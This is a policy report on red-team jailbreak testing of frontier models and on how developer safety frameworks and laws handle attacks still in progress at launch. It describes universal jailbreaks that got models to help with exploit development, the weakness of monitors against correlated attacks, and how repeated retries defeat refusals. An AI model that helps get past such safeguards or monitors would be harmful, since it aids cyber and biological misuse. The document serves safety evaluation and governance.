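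UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer should therefore assume that another jailbreak exists and ask how much effort it would take to find. Developers learn almost nothing about this by replaying old attacks. They learn more by testing variations, because a narrow patch will fail against some of them. The best test is to give the repaired version to the people who broke the safeguards, with more time to attack it. They know how the old attack worked and have no stake in the repair. If they now need weeks where they once needed hours, the developer has some evidence that undiscovered attacks are also harder to find. The configuration issue prevented this test for GPT-5.5.

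### GPT-5.6, repaired and broken again

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, as a family of three models, of which Sol was the most capable. This time UK AISI was able to test the fixes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks in areas such as exploit development, apparently without reducing its hacking skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

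The GPT-5.6 testing is also the best available evidence about GPT-5.5. Each later round checked OpenAI's repairs, which UK AISI could not do for GPT-5.5 in April, and the repairs failed every time. GPT-5.6 had additional defences, so GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards would probably have failed such a check as well. That result might not have changed OpenAI's decision to launch, since it launched GPT-5.6 in July knowing that the repairs had failed.

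Unlike a criminal, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, and could see the classifiers' labels in real time. That access may have helped it find the jailbreaks, though others might be able to use them without it. The AI Security Leaderboard's testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because they lacked UK AISI's access or skill, or because OpenAI's last repairs were better than the earlier ones, but the public evidence does not show which.

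OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark whose tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after further repairs.

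These are good measurements of an incomplete attack because they separate how much the jailbreak weakens the model from how often the safeguards stop it. But OpenAI reported the 0% only for "this attack". In hours of work, UK AISI's testers found jailbreaks that seem to have been more useful than the best one found by 80 chip-years of automated search. A developer that cites the size of its automated search as evidence of safety should first show that the search can find the kind of attack good human testers find.

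Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, from June 3, with much of the same inside information. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks and counted an attack as a candidate if it produced prohibited output on several examples. OpenAI then tried the candidates on longer benchmarks and reported that it had mitigated all the findings before launch. This is stronger evidence than a single replay at the end, since the testers were working while OpenAI made repairs, but it covers only the attacks they found.

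OpenAI also made Sol's cyber safeguards stricter, and they block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. Some of the blocked activity was harmless, which is why the company let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The increase could come from catching many more attacks or from a much wider safety margin. Either would hinder an attacker whose requests still look suspicious, but would do little against a jailbreak that makes them look innocent.

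The same distinction affects how to read the monitor's score. On a deliberately difficult test set, the full monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases and 94.8% of biological ones. The cyber misses are less alarming if, as OpenAI argued, serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If the misses were independent, an attacker would get five dangerous turns in a row past the cyber monitor only about once in 3,600 attempts. With a universal jailbreak they aren't independent, because whatever gets past the monitor once will tend to get past it again. OpenAI therefore had good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks.

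OpenAI went further and claimed that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns. As with the Lantern rival, this is true only if the attacker has to start again after each failure. So how much task-specific jailbreaks matter again depends on whether OpenAI's account enforcement stops people from retrying.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though the best testers expected to break in again. Its strongest argument was that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. By this argument, the safeguards had to make large-scale misuse harder but did not have to hold against every expert. The argument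 is reasonable, and it would have applied to GPT-5.5 as well. OpenAI warned, however, that the defenders' advantage might narrow as models got better at attacking.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra followed eight weeks later, and OpenAI could no longer use that argument in the same form. It classed Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An attacker with a jailbreak unknown to OpenAI would therefore gain considerably more than before.

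OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest evidence comes from a fixed set of adversarial prompts that OpenAI ran against the models without their classifiers. On the cyber prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 57%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% and Astra 91.5%. The rate barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, when OpenAI was working mainly on the classifiers. On the high-risk biology prompts, refusals rose from 5.8% for Sol to 97.3% for Astra.

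The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to beat its earlier models. But half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against Astra having learned the test. Astra is also less secure than 91.5% suggests if attackers can keep trying. Someone who drew ten prompts at random from a large set like this one would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time, though they would still have to get past the classifiers.

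OpenAI also tested more than old attacks. Jailbreaks from earlier testing produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploit development, and systematic variations on established attacks also failed. This suggests that the repairs covered more than the exact attacks testers had reported. The public account of GPT-5.5 lacked such evidence. A search for new methods, however, found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against new and adapted attacks when it published the card.

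The four private organisations testing Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had learned the company's systems over several launches, so this is a real improvement on GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI had to fix problems found in testing. But the criteria were demanding, because a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block while leaving the model able to do the work. Weaker or narrower attacks may still exist. The testers also seem to have had less information than the outside testers in July. OpenAI mentions giving them feedback on blocking decisions, but the July testers could also read the monitor's reasoning.

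SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, independently tested the biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra includes no result from UK AISI, although the institute contributed to the card's sections on the model's alignment and on how well monitors can follow its reasoning. UK AISI may have attacked the safeguards without OpenAI publishing the result. Either way, the public cannot tell whether the team that broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, and GPT-5.6 in every round, would have found Astra any harder to break. A result from that team would have been the most informative single piece of evidence on the claim that Astra is significantly more robust.

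### GPT-6.2 Astra, and a fix that an outsider checked

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, partly reversed the trend. OpenAI saw regressions in the model's resistance to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting its refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with reporting this plainly but described the problem as only partly mitigated. The regression is a reason not to carry evidence over from one model to the next, since a new model can lose a protection its predecessor had even when the developer has been trying to strengthen it.

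SecureBio found one such loss before release. It received access on October 26 and tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards. With the biological classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused under similar conditions. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. When it reran the benchmark, the updated version refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before launch.

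The attack was always incomplete, because every version with the full production safeguards refused the task. OpenAI repaired the inner layer even though the outer one was holding, which restored a second obstacle for anyone who gets past the classifiers. SecureBio's check of the repair was narrow, because it used the benchmark that had exposed the problem, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more cautious about others. But an outsider had found the weakness and then confirmed that it was gone, and the whole exchange took place in the three weeks before launch.

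A comparable check of the cyber safeguards would be harder, since the testers would have to build new attacks on long tasks, not just rerun a set of questions. It would also be more valuable. In December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke through in all 12 runs. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had turned the cyber safeguards off for these tests, so the results measure what a complete jailbreak could unlock, not how hard it would be to build one.

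## What safety frameworks and laws require before launch

Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models whose safeguards skilled testers were still breaking, and neither company's main safety policy forbade it. Both policies require senior staff to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but neither specifies what they must do when testing ends with an incomplete attack. American law mostly holds developers to what they have promised in such policies. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further, but it also lets the developer judge whether the risk is acceptable.

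### Capability thresholds and safeguard thresholds

A capability threshold determines when a model needs safeguards. For example, Lantern might decide that it needs a classifier once its model can explain an illusion well enough for a carpenter to build it. A safeguard threshold determines when those safeguards are good enough. Lantern might launch only if a professional magician, given a week, can get no more than one illusion past the classifier.

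An incomplete attack is evidence about a model's safeguards, and developers have set much vaguer thresholds for safeguards than for capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the components shared by twelve developers' policies, and some of these thresholds are fairly precise. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework's test for the safeguards on such a model is only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

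A practical reason for the difference is that safeguards are harder to measure than capabilities. A developer can measure a model's capabilities by setting it tasks, but a safeguard's strength depends on who attacks it, for how long and with what access, and it can fall suddenly when somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule that could in principle have stopped a launch. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy included a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place in time.

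Anthropic removed the unilateral promise in version 3.0. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect on July 8, it again argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

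The recommendations include the safeguard threshold. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this argument to require a strong case that jailbreakers cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around the safeguards. If a model could help create new chemical or biological weapons, the safeguards should also hold against well-resourced teams.

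Safeguards could meet the standard and still allow a jailbreak that only sometimes carries a model through several steps, like UK AISI's on Fable 5, because such an attack does not work "reliably". The word "sustainably" means that fast repairs also count in the developer's favor. But the standard describes an attack at one moment and has no provision for one that is improving daily.

Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it cannot guarantee it against "continually adaptive attackers". It commits more firmly to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and to maintaining access controls, red-teaming and bug bounties. But protection that was adequate for earlier models may be too weak for much more capable ones.

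The policy still includes two commitments to delay. Both concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

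In other cases, Anthropic can still choose to pause and says it "would strongly consider" doing so. An incomplete attack, however serious, does not by itself trigger either commitment.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. This check is useful because a company may be tempted to make that argument whatever its testing finds.

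Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months rather than with every model, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must obtain outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but the policy does not require it to hold a launch until they do. A yearly outside audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

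The policy has a bigger gap for the attacks in the previous sections, because none of its four capability thresholds is about hacking. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. UK AISI's work on Fable 5's cyber safeguards therefore fell outside the part of the policy that comes closest to a safeguard threshold.

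Anthropic deals with hacking in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote the framework to comply with California's law and other regulations, so the division matters because the framework is a legal document. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and includes capability tiers and an approach to mitigations. It mentions no rule for incomplete attacks in its summary of the framework.

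### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" test

OpenAI's procedure comes closer to a rule. For each way severe harm might occur, the company chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and "an efficacy threshold". It may therefore have numerical safeguard thresholds internally, but the published framework contains none.

The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. More evaluation is the natural response to an unfinished attack, but the group does not have to request it. The group also tries to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours a quick repair over a long retest in close cases.

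OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. A skilled team's jailbreak surely counts. This promise is the closest either company comes to an explicit rule about incomplete attacks, but it sets no deadline for the review and does not require OpenAI to hold the launch until the review is over.

The framework's appendix gives some idea of what would satisfy "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI should address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims:

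- users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model;
- monitoring will catch them before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale";
- the people with access will not misuse it.

A jailbreak that disproves the first claim doesn't necessarily block a launch, because OpenAI can rely on the second instead. That is reasonable if monitoring is independent of the defences the jailbreak got past, which was doubtful for GPT-5.5. The test also covers only *known* routes, so a developer that searches less thoroughly has fewer routes to address.

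The appendix also suggests good ways to measure safeguards, including how successful red-teamers are relative to their resources, how quickly OpenAI patches a new jailbreak, and how many accounts testers can create without detection. The first measure is close to an attack trajectory. If OpenAI published a threshold for it, outsiders could see whether UK AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 counted as a failure. But OpenAI offers these measures as examples and does not commit to using them.

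Outside testing of safeguards is optional too. OpenAI arranges it if the company thinks a launch warrants it and good testers are available, so it could release GPT-5.5 without UK AISI's check of the repairs and still follow its framework. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the advisory group, so the group cannot block it by delaying. The board can reverse the decision.

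OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. So an incomplete attack that was unacceptable under the original requirements could become acceptable after a competitor's release.

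The framework is much stricter about capabilities. If a model reaches "Critical" capability in hacking, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When it published this rule in April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI was still preparing another version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and set out the stronger safeguards it required. A capability threshold can evidently slow a leading developer down, although OpenAI also writes the safeguard standard that ends the halt.

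### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigations. Google published this version (3.1) in April, before it released Gemini 4. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company added lower capability levels that trigger an assessment earlier, and raised its security standard for misuse risks to protect better against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Neither change sets how hard a model must be to jailbreak.

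Google relies on "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). For Gemini 4, an incomplete attack would be one piece of evidence in Google's judgement of the overall risk. Making that judgement explicit is better because somebody has to take responsibility for it, but Google still chooses how much risk is acceptable.

Meta's framework of July 2025 attached clearer consequences to its risk levels. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta may release a model that gives no significant uplift towards a catastrophe. It will not release one that gives significant uplift, and it will stop developing one that could uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. How these rules apply to an incomplete attack depends on whether Meta counts uplift only to ordinary users or also to attackers, because a model that gives ordinary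 users no dangerous help may still give a good deal to someone with a partial jailbreak. If Meta publishes the model's weights, it should assume that attackers will remove the safeguards completely.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, was unusual in setting a number for its safeguards. Its framework of August 2025 made deployment conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like biological or chemical weapons. It is unclear whether the company still applies this limit.

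The answer rate is the share of a particular set of questions that the model answers under particular conditions. It is easy to check and to compare between versions, and it would reveal a model that had barely learned to refuse. But a low average can hide a complete failure on one topic. Suppose Lantern tests its assistant on 300 questions, covering the twelve steps of 25 different shows. If the model refuses every question about 24 shows but answers all twelve about the other, its answer rate is 4%. It passes, even though a rival could use its answers to copy that whole show.

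As with Astra's refusals, the result also depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asks the same question 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The result also depends on the type of attack. Grok 4.5 would far exceed a limit of 1 in 20 under the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, found for it, but it could pass a test that used only plain requests. A numerical limit is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the attacks, the number of attempts and what counts as an answer.

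The table compares the five frameworks. The rows for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 versions.

| Developer | Who decides | Main evidence | Published safeguard number | Response to an incomplete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal risk assessment, including how well safeguards work | None | None specified |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the risk from other developers' models | None, though it sets "efficacy thresholds" internally | Review whether the safeguards are sufficient |
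| Google DeepMind | Google | Capability tests and a wider risk assessment | None known | Part of the overall judgement |
| Meta | Meta | Uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | None known | No release if Meta finds significant uplift |
| xAI | xAI | Share of restricted queries answered | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No deployment if the answer rate reaches the limit |

### The European Code of Practice

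The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. These companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must base their decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They must define their criteria for acceptable risk beforehand and explain them. If a risk fails the criteria, the developer must address it before going ahead, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the release. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), safety mitigations must be appropriate throughout the model's life, including after launch.

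The Code also requires a safety margin, which is room for error in the developer's estimate of the risk. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the testing, later improvements in what the model can do, and the possibility that someone will get round the safeguards. Anthropic uses the same phrase differently, for the harmless requests that it deliberately blocks.

This provision is the most useful in these texts for dealing with incomplete attacks. Suppose Lantern will accept the risk only if copying a show would take the rival at least 100 hours. Its testers had little time, so it adds a 50% margin, which raises the requirement to 150 hours. If the testers have copied part of a show and estimate that copying all of it would take 120 hours, Lantern should not launch without further work, even though the attack is unfinished. The margin makes uncertainty count against launching, whereas uncertainty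 counts in favour of launching if the only test is whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak.

Lantern itself chose the 100 hours and the margin, which is a weakness. A developer that sets lenient criteria can comply while accepting a lot of risk, unless regulators challenge its reasons.

A framework that sets numerical thresholds for harm may still not specify how hard a model's safeguards should be to break. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published separately in May 2026, describes how the company's practices match the Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). It defines a systemic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, according to Rework. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These figures set how bad an outcome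 must be before each framework applies, but they don't specify how many hours a team like UK AISI should need to break the safeguards.

### American laws and voluntary commitments

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Secure Privacy, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. The large developers' reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. An incomplete attack might well appear in such a summary, but the law does not set a level of risk at which the developer must withhold the model.

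The law holds companies to their own promises. If a developer's framework included a commitment to delay launch whenever outside testers were still making progress, launching anyway would be a violation. A commitment only to consider all the evidence would be much harder to violate, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

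Violations are also hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law for obtaining "disclosure of intent" when managing catastrophic risk takes demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a jailbreak that testers find before release would probably not count, because it has hurt nobody.

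Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensified. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally. This did not contradict what it had said, because the commitment was part of its voluntary policy and Anthropic withdrew it openly. But it shows that the law does little to protect a commitment that a company is willing to withdraw publicly.

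New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have asked whether it was reasonable to launch while a known attack was still progressing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding proposals failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

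Congress has not set a standard for launches. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, could direct federal agencies but could not give them powers over companies that no statute provides. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that ignored it would risk its reputation and its relations with the government, but not a legal penalty.

The government can still stop a model, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after the June order. It had published no standard for when a weakness in the safeguards justified doing so, so Anthropic could not have known in advance that Amazon's finding would lead to Fable 5 going offline while UK AISI's more serious finding would not.

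### The cost of breaking four models

FAR.AI has tried to supply a common measure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and could break Grok in its weakest area for $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000 by its methods.

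According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, FAR.AI collected public jailbreaks, added a few of its own and combined them into roughly 1,500 attacks, some at random and some with an expert's guidance. The test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees a refusal, changes the prompt and tries again, so Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes it as a minimum that any released model should pass.

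This makes the low prices much more informative than the high one. If a random combination of known tricks can jailbreak a model for $24, the safeguards offer hardly any protection, and the testers' special skill or access can't account for the result. The $14,000 figure is only a lower bound for one unsophisticated kind of attack. UK AISI often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, and a few hours of an expert's time can cost less than $14,000. The institute had inside information that a criminal would lack, but its results are still a good reason not to treat $14,000 as the price of breaking the model.

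The prices also measure only the cost of finding a jailbreak. They don't reflect the cost of copying one or how long it keeps working. A cheap jailbreak that works for an hour may do less harm than an expensive one that works for a month.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use. Companies therefore can't easily object that it is impractical. However, if current practice is inadequate across the industry, the standard will be too. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, so it has some interest in more testing, but it is hard to dismiss the low prices on that ground.

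When testing finds an incomplete attack, a minimum standard like this decides the easy cases, because a model that fails it should not launch. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both passed FAR.AI's tests, and the difficult question for both was what to do about attackers much more capable than those the tests covered.

### Judgement or fixed numbers

The best argument for judgement is that numbers in this field go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, but the company once missed the deadline by three days because its staff were improving the tests (Anthropic, 2026). It later lengthened the interval to six months after finding that the shorter one made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It also dropped a rule about using 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities. Following the number could have made the evidence worse in each case.

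A number can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on models with their safeguards switched on, but abandoned this in 2025, calling it a "flawed approach". A model can score badly on such a test because it refuses the questions, and a single jailbreak may restore the score. Incomplete attacks are especially hard to summarize in one number. Two attacks that each succeed on 5% of tasks are very different if one reaches only the harmless requests in Anthropic's safety margin and the other produces working exploits.

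Relying on judgement is a problem because the people judging work for the company that wants to launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks that researchers report to them. Commercial pressure affects well-meaning companies too. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that a developer needs investors' money to stay at the frontier, and that investors will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Employees who want to delay a launch can find very little support in a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

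Critics of Anthropic's rewrite had a similar worry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

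FAR.AI's results are the strongest evidence on this side. Google and xAI had both published frameworks for keeping severe risks acceptable, and both offered models that an attacker could break for less than the price of a cheap laptop. They may have judged that the models were not capable enough for this to matter, in which case they should defend that as a claim about capability thresholds. Otherwise, they accepted safeguards far weaker than those other companies had shown to be possible.

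On balance, developers should use fixed numbers for the floor and for the amount of testing, and judgement for how serious an attack is. The amount of testing especially needs a rule, because a company in a hurry is likely to cut it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a minimum amount of testing, and a shorter test makes it more likely that an attack will be incomplete on launch day only because testers ran out of time.

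Industry-wide rules may be coming. OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models pass an agreed threshold, though *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the first check. A modest rule could fill some of that gap without requiring anyone to predict future attacks. If outside testers were still making progress when their time ran out, or could not check a repair, the developer would have to either give them a fixed number of extra days or publish its reasons for refusing. Anthropic and OpenAI could still have launched Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 under such a rule, but they would first have had to explain why another week of testing was not worthwhile.

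## Scoring an incomplete attack with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

How much extra testing an incomplete attack deserves depends partly on how severe it already is. When the US government took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it and Anthropic had no agreed terms for discussing severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), to provide them. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (None, or "Informational") through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). According to Quartz (2026), the partners working on it included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the disputed jailbreak.

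Grading jailbreaks makes sense if developers cannot eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard a particular jailbreak is to find or how much harm it could do, both of which the scale is meant to grade.

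### The four axes

Capability gain, the draft's term for uplift, is how far a successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the scanners, exploit collections and AI models they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. A jailbreak scores lower if only some of its output works and it takes an expert to tell which parts. At Lantern, a rival would gain little from twelve explanations of the levitation if only one was right and the rival couldn't tell which.

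Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that one technique works for. A technique that works for only one vulnerability scores 0. Breadth also matters when an attack has many steps, because a broad technique is more likely to work for all of them.

Ease of weaponization measures the work that remains once the attacker has the recipe for the jailbreak. The score is high if the model does most of that work, and low if the attacker needs many retries and skill at prompting language models. Anthropic counts hacking expertise separately, under capability gain, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other.

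Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique. A public technique gets the highest score. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. In Anthropic's first outline of the scale, on June 30, the low scores were for techniques that required specialist knowledge, and the outline did not mention confidentiality. The confidentiality rule makes a large difference to the score of anything found in pre-release testing.

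### From four scores to one level

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability could still score points on the other three axes for being famous, easy and very broad.

Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level from 0 to 4. The assessor may raise this level if the total seems to understate the risk, but may not lower it. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

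SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that the same behaviour gets a different rating depending on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets the same answer today provides no gain, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the level drops to CJS-0.

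This is the right way to measure uplift, but CJS levels go out of date as a result. It also gives developers a reason to test weaker models before arguing about severity, as Anthropic did with Amazon's finding.

### Scoring UK AISI's attack on Fable 5

The draft-scale scores below are this reference's own, and neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has endorsed them. They cover UK AISI's interim finding on launch day, and the same attack if it had become reliable on complete long tasks. Two axes have scores in words because the public evidence does not support anything more precise.

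| Axis | At launch | If completed | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 | Yes |
| Breadth | Moderate | Moderate or high | Perhaps |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Yes |
| Discoverability | 0 | 0 | No |
| Likely level | Low or Medium | High | Yes |

Capability gain is the least certain of the launch scores. The jailbreak got answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it intends to block, so the attack had got past the safety margin. But a weaker model might have given equally good answers. If so, the capability gain was zero and the whole finding was CJS-0, even though the attack was advancing quickly. A score of 2 assumes that the answers were better than a weaker model's, but that an attacker would still have had to do much of the work.

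The completed attack scores a 4 because of what the model can do without its safeguards. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, the model succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The score assumes the jailbreak would leave most of this ability intact, as OpenAI's best automated jailbreak did with GPT-5.6.

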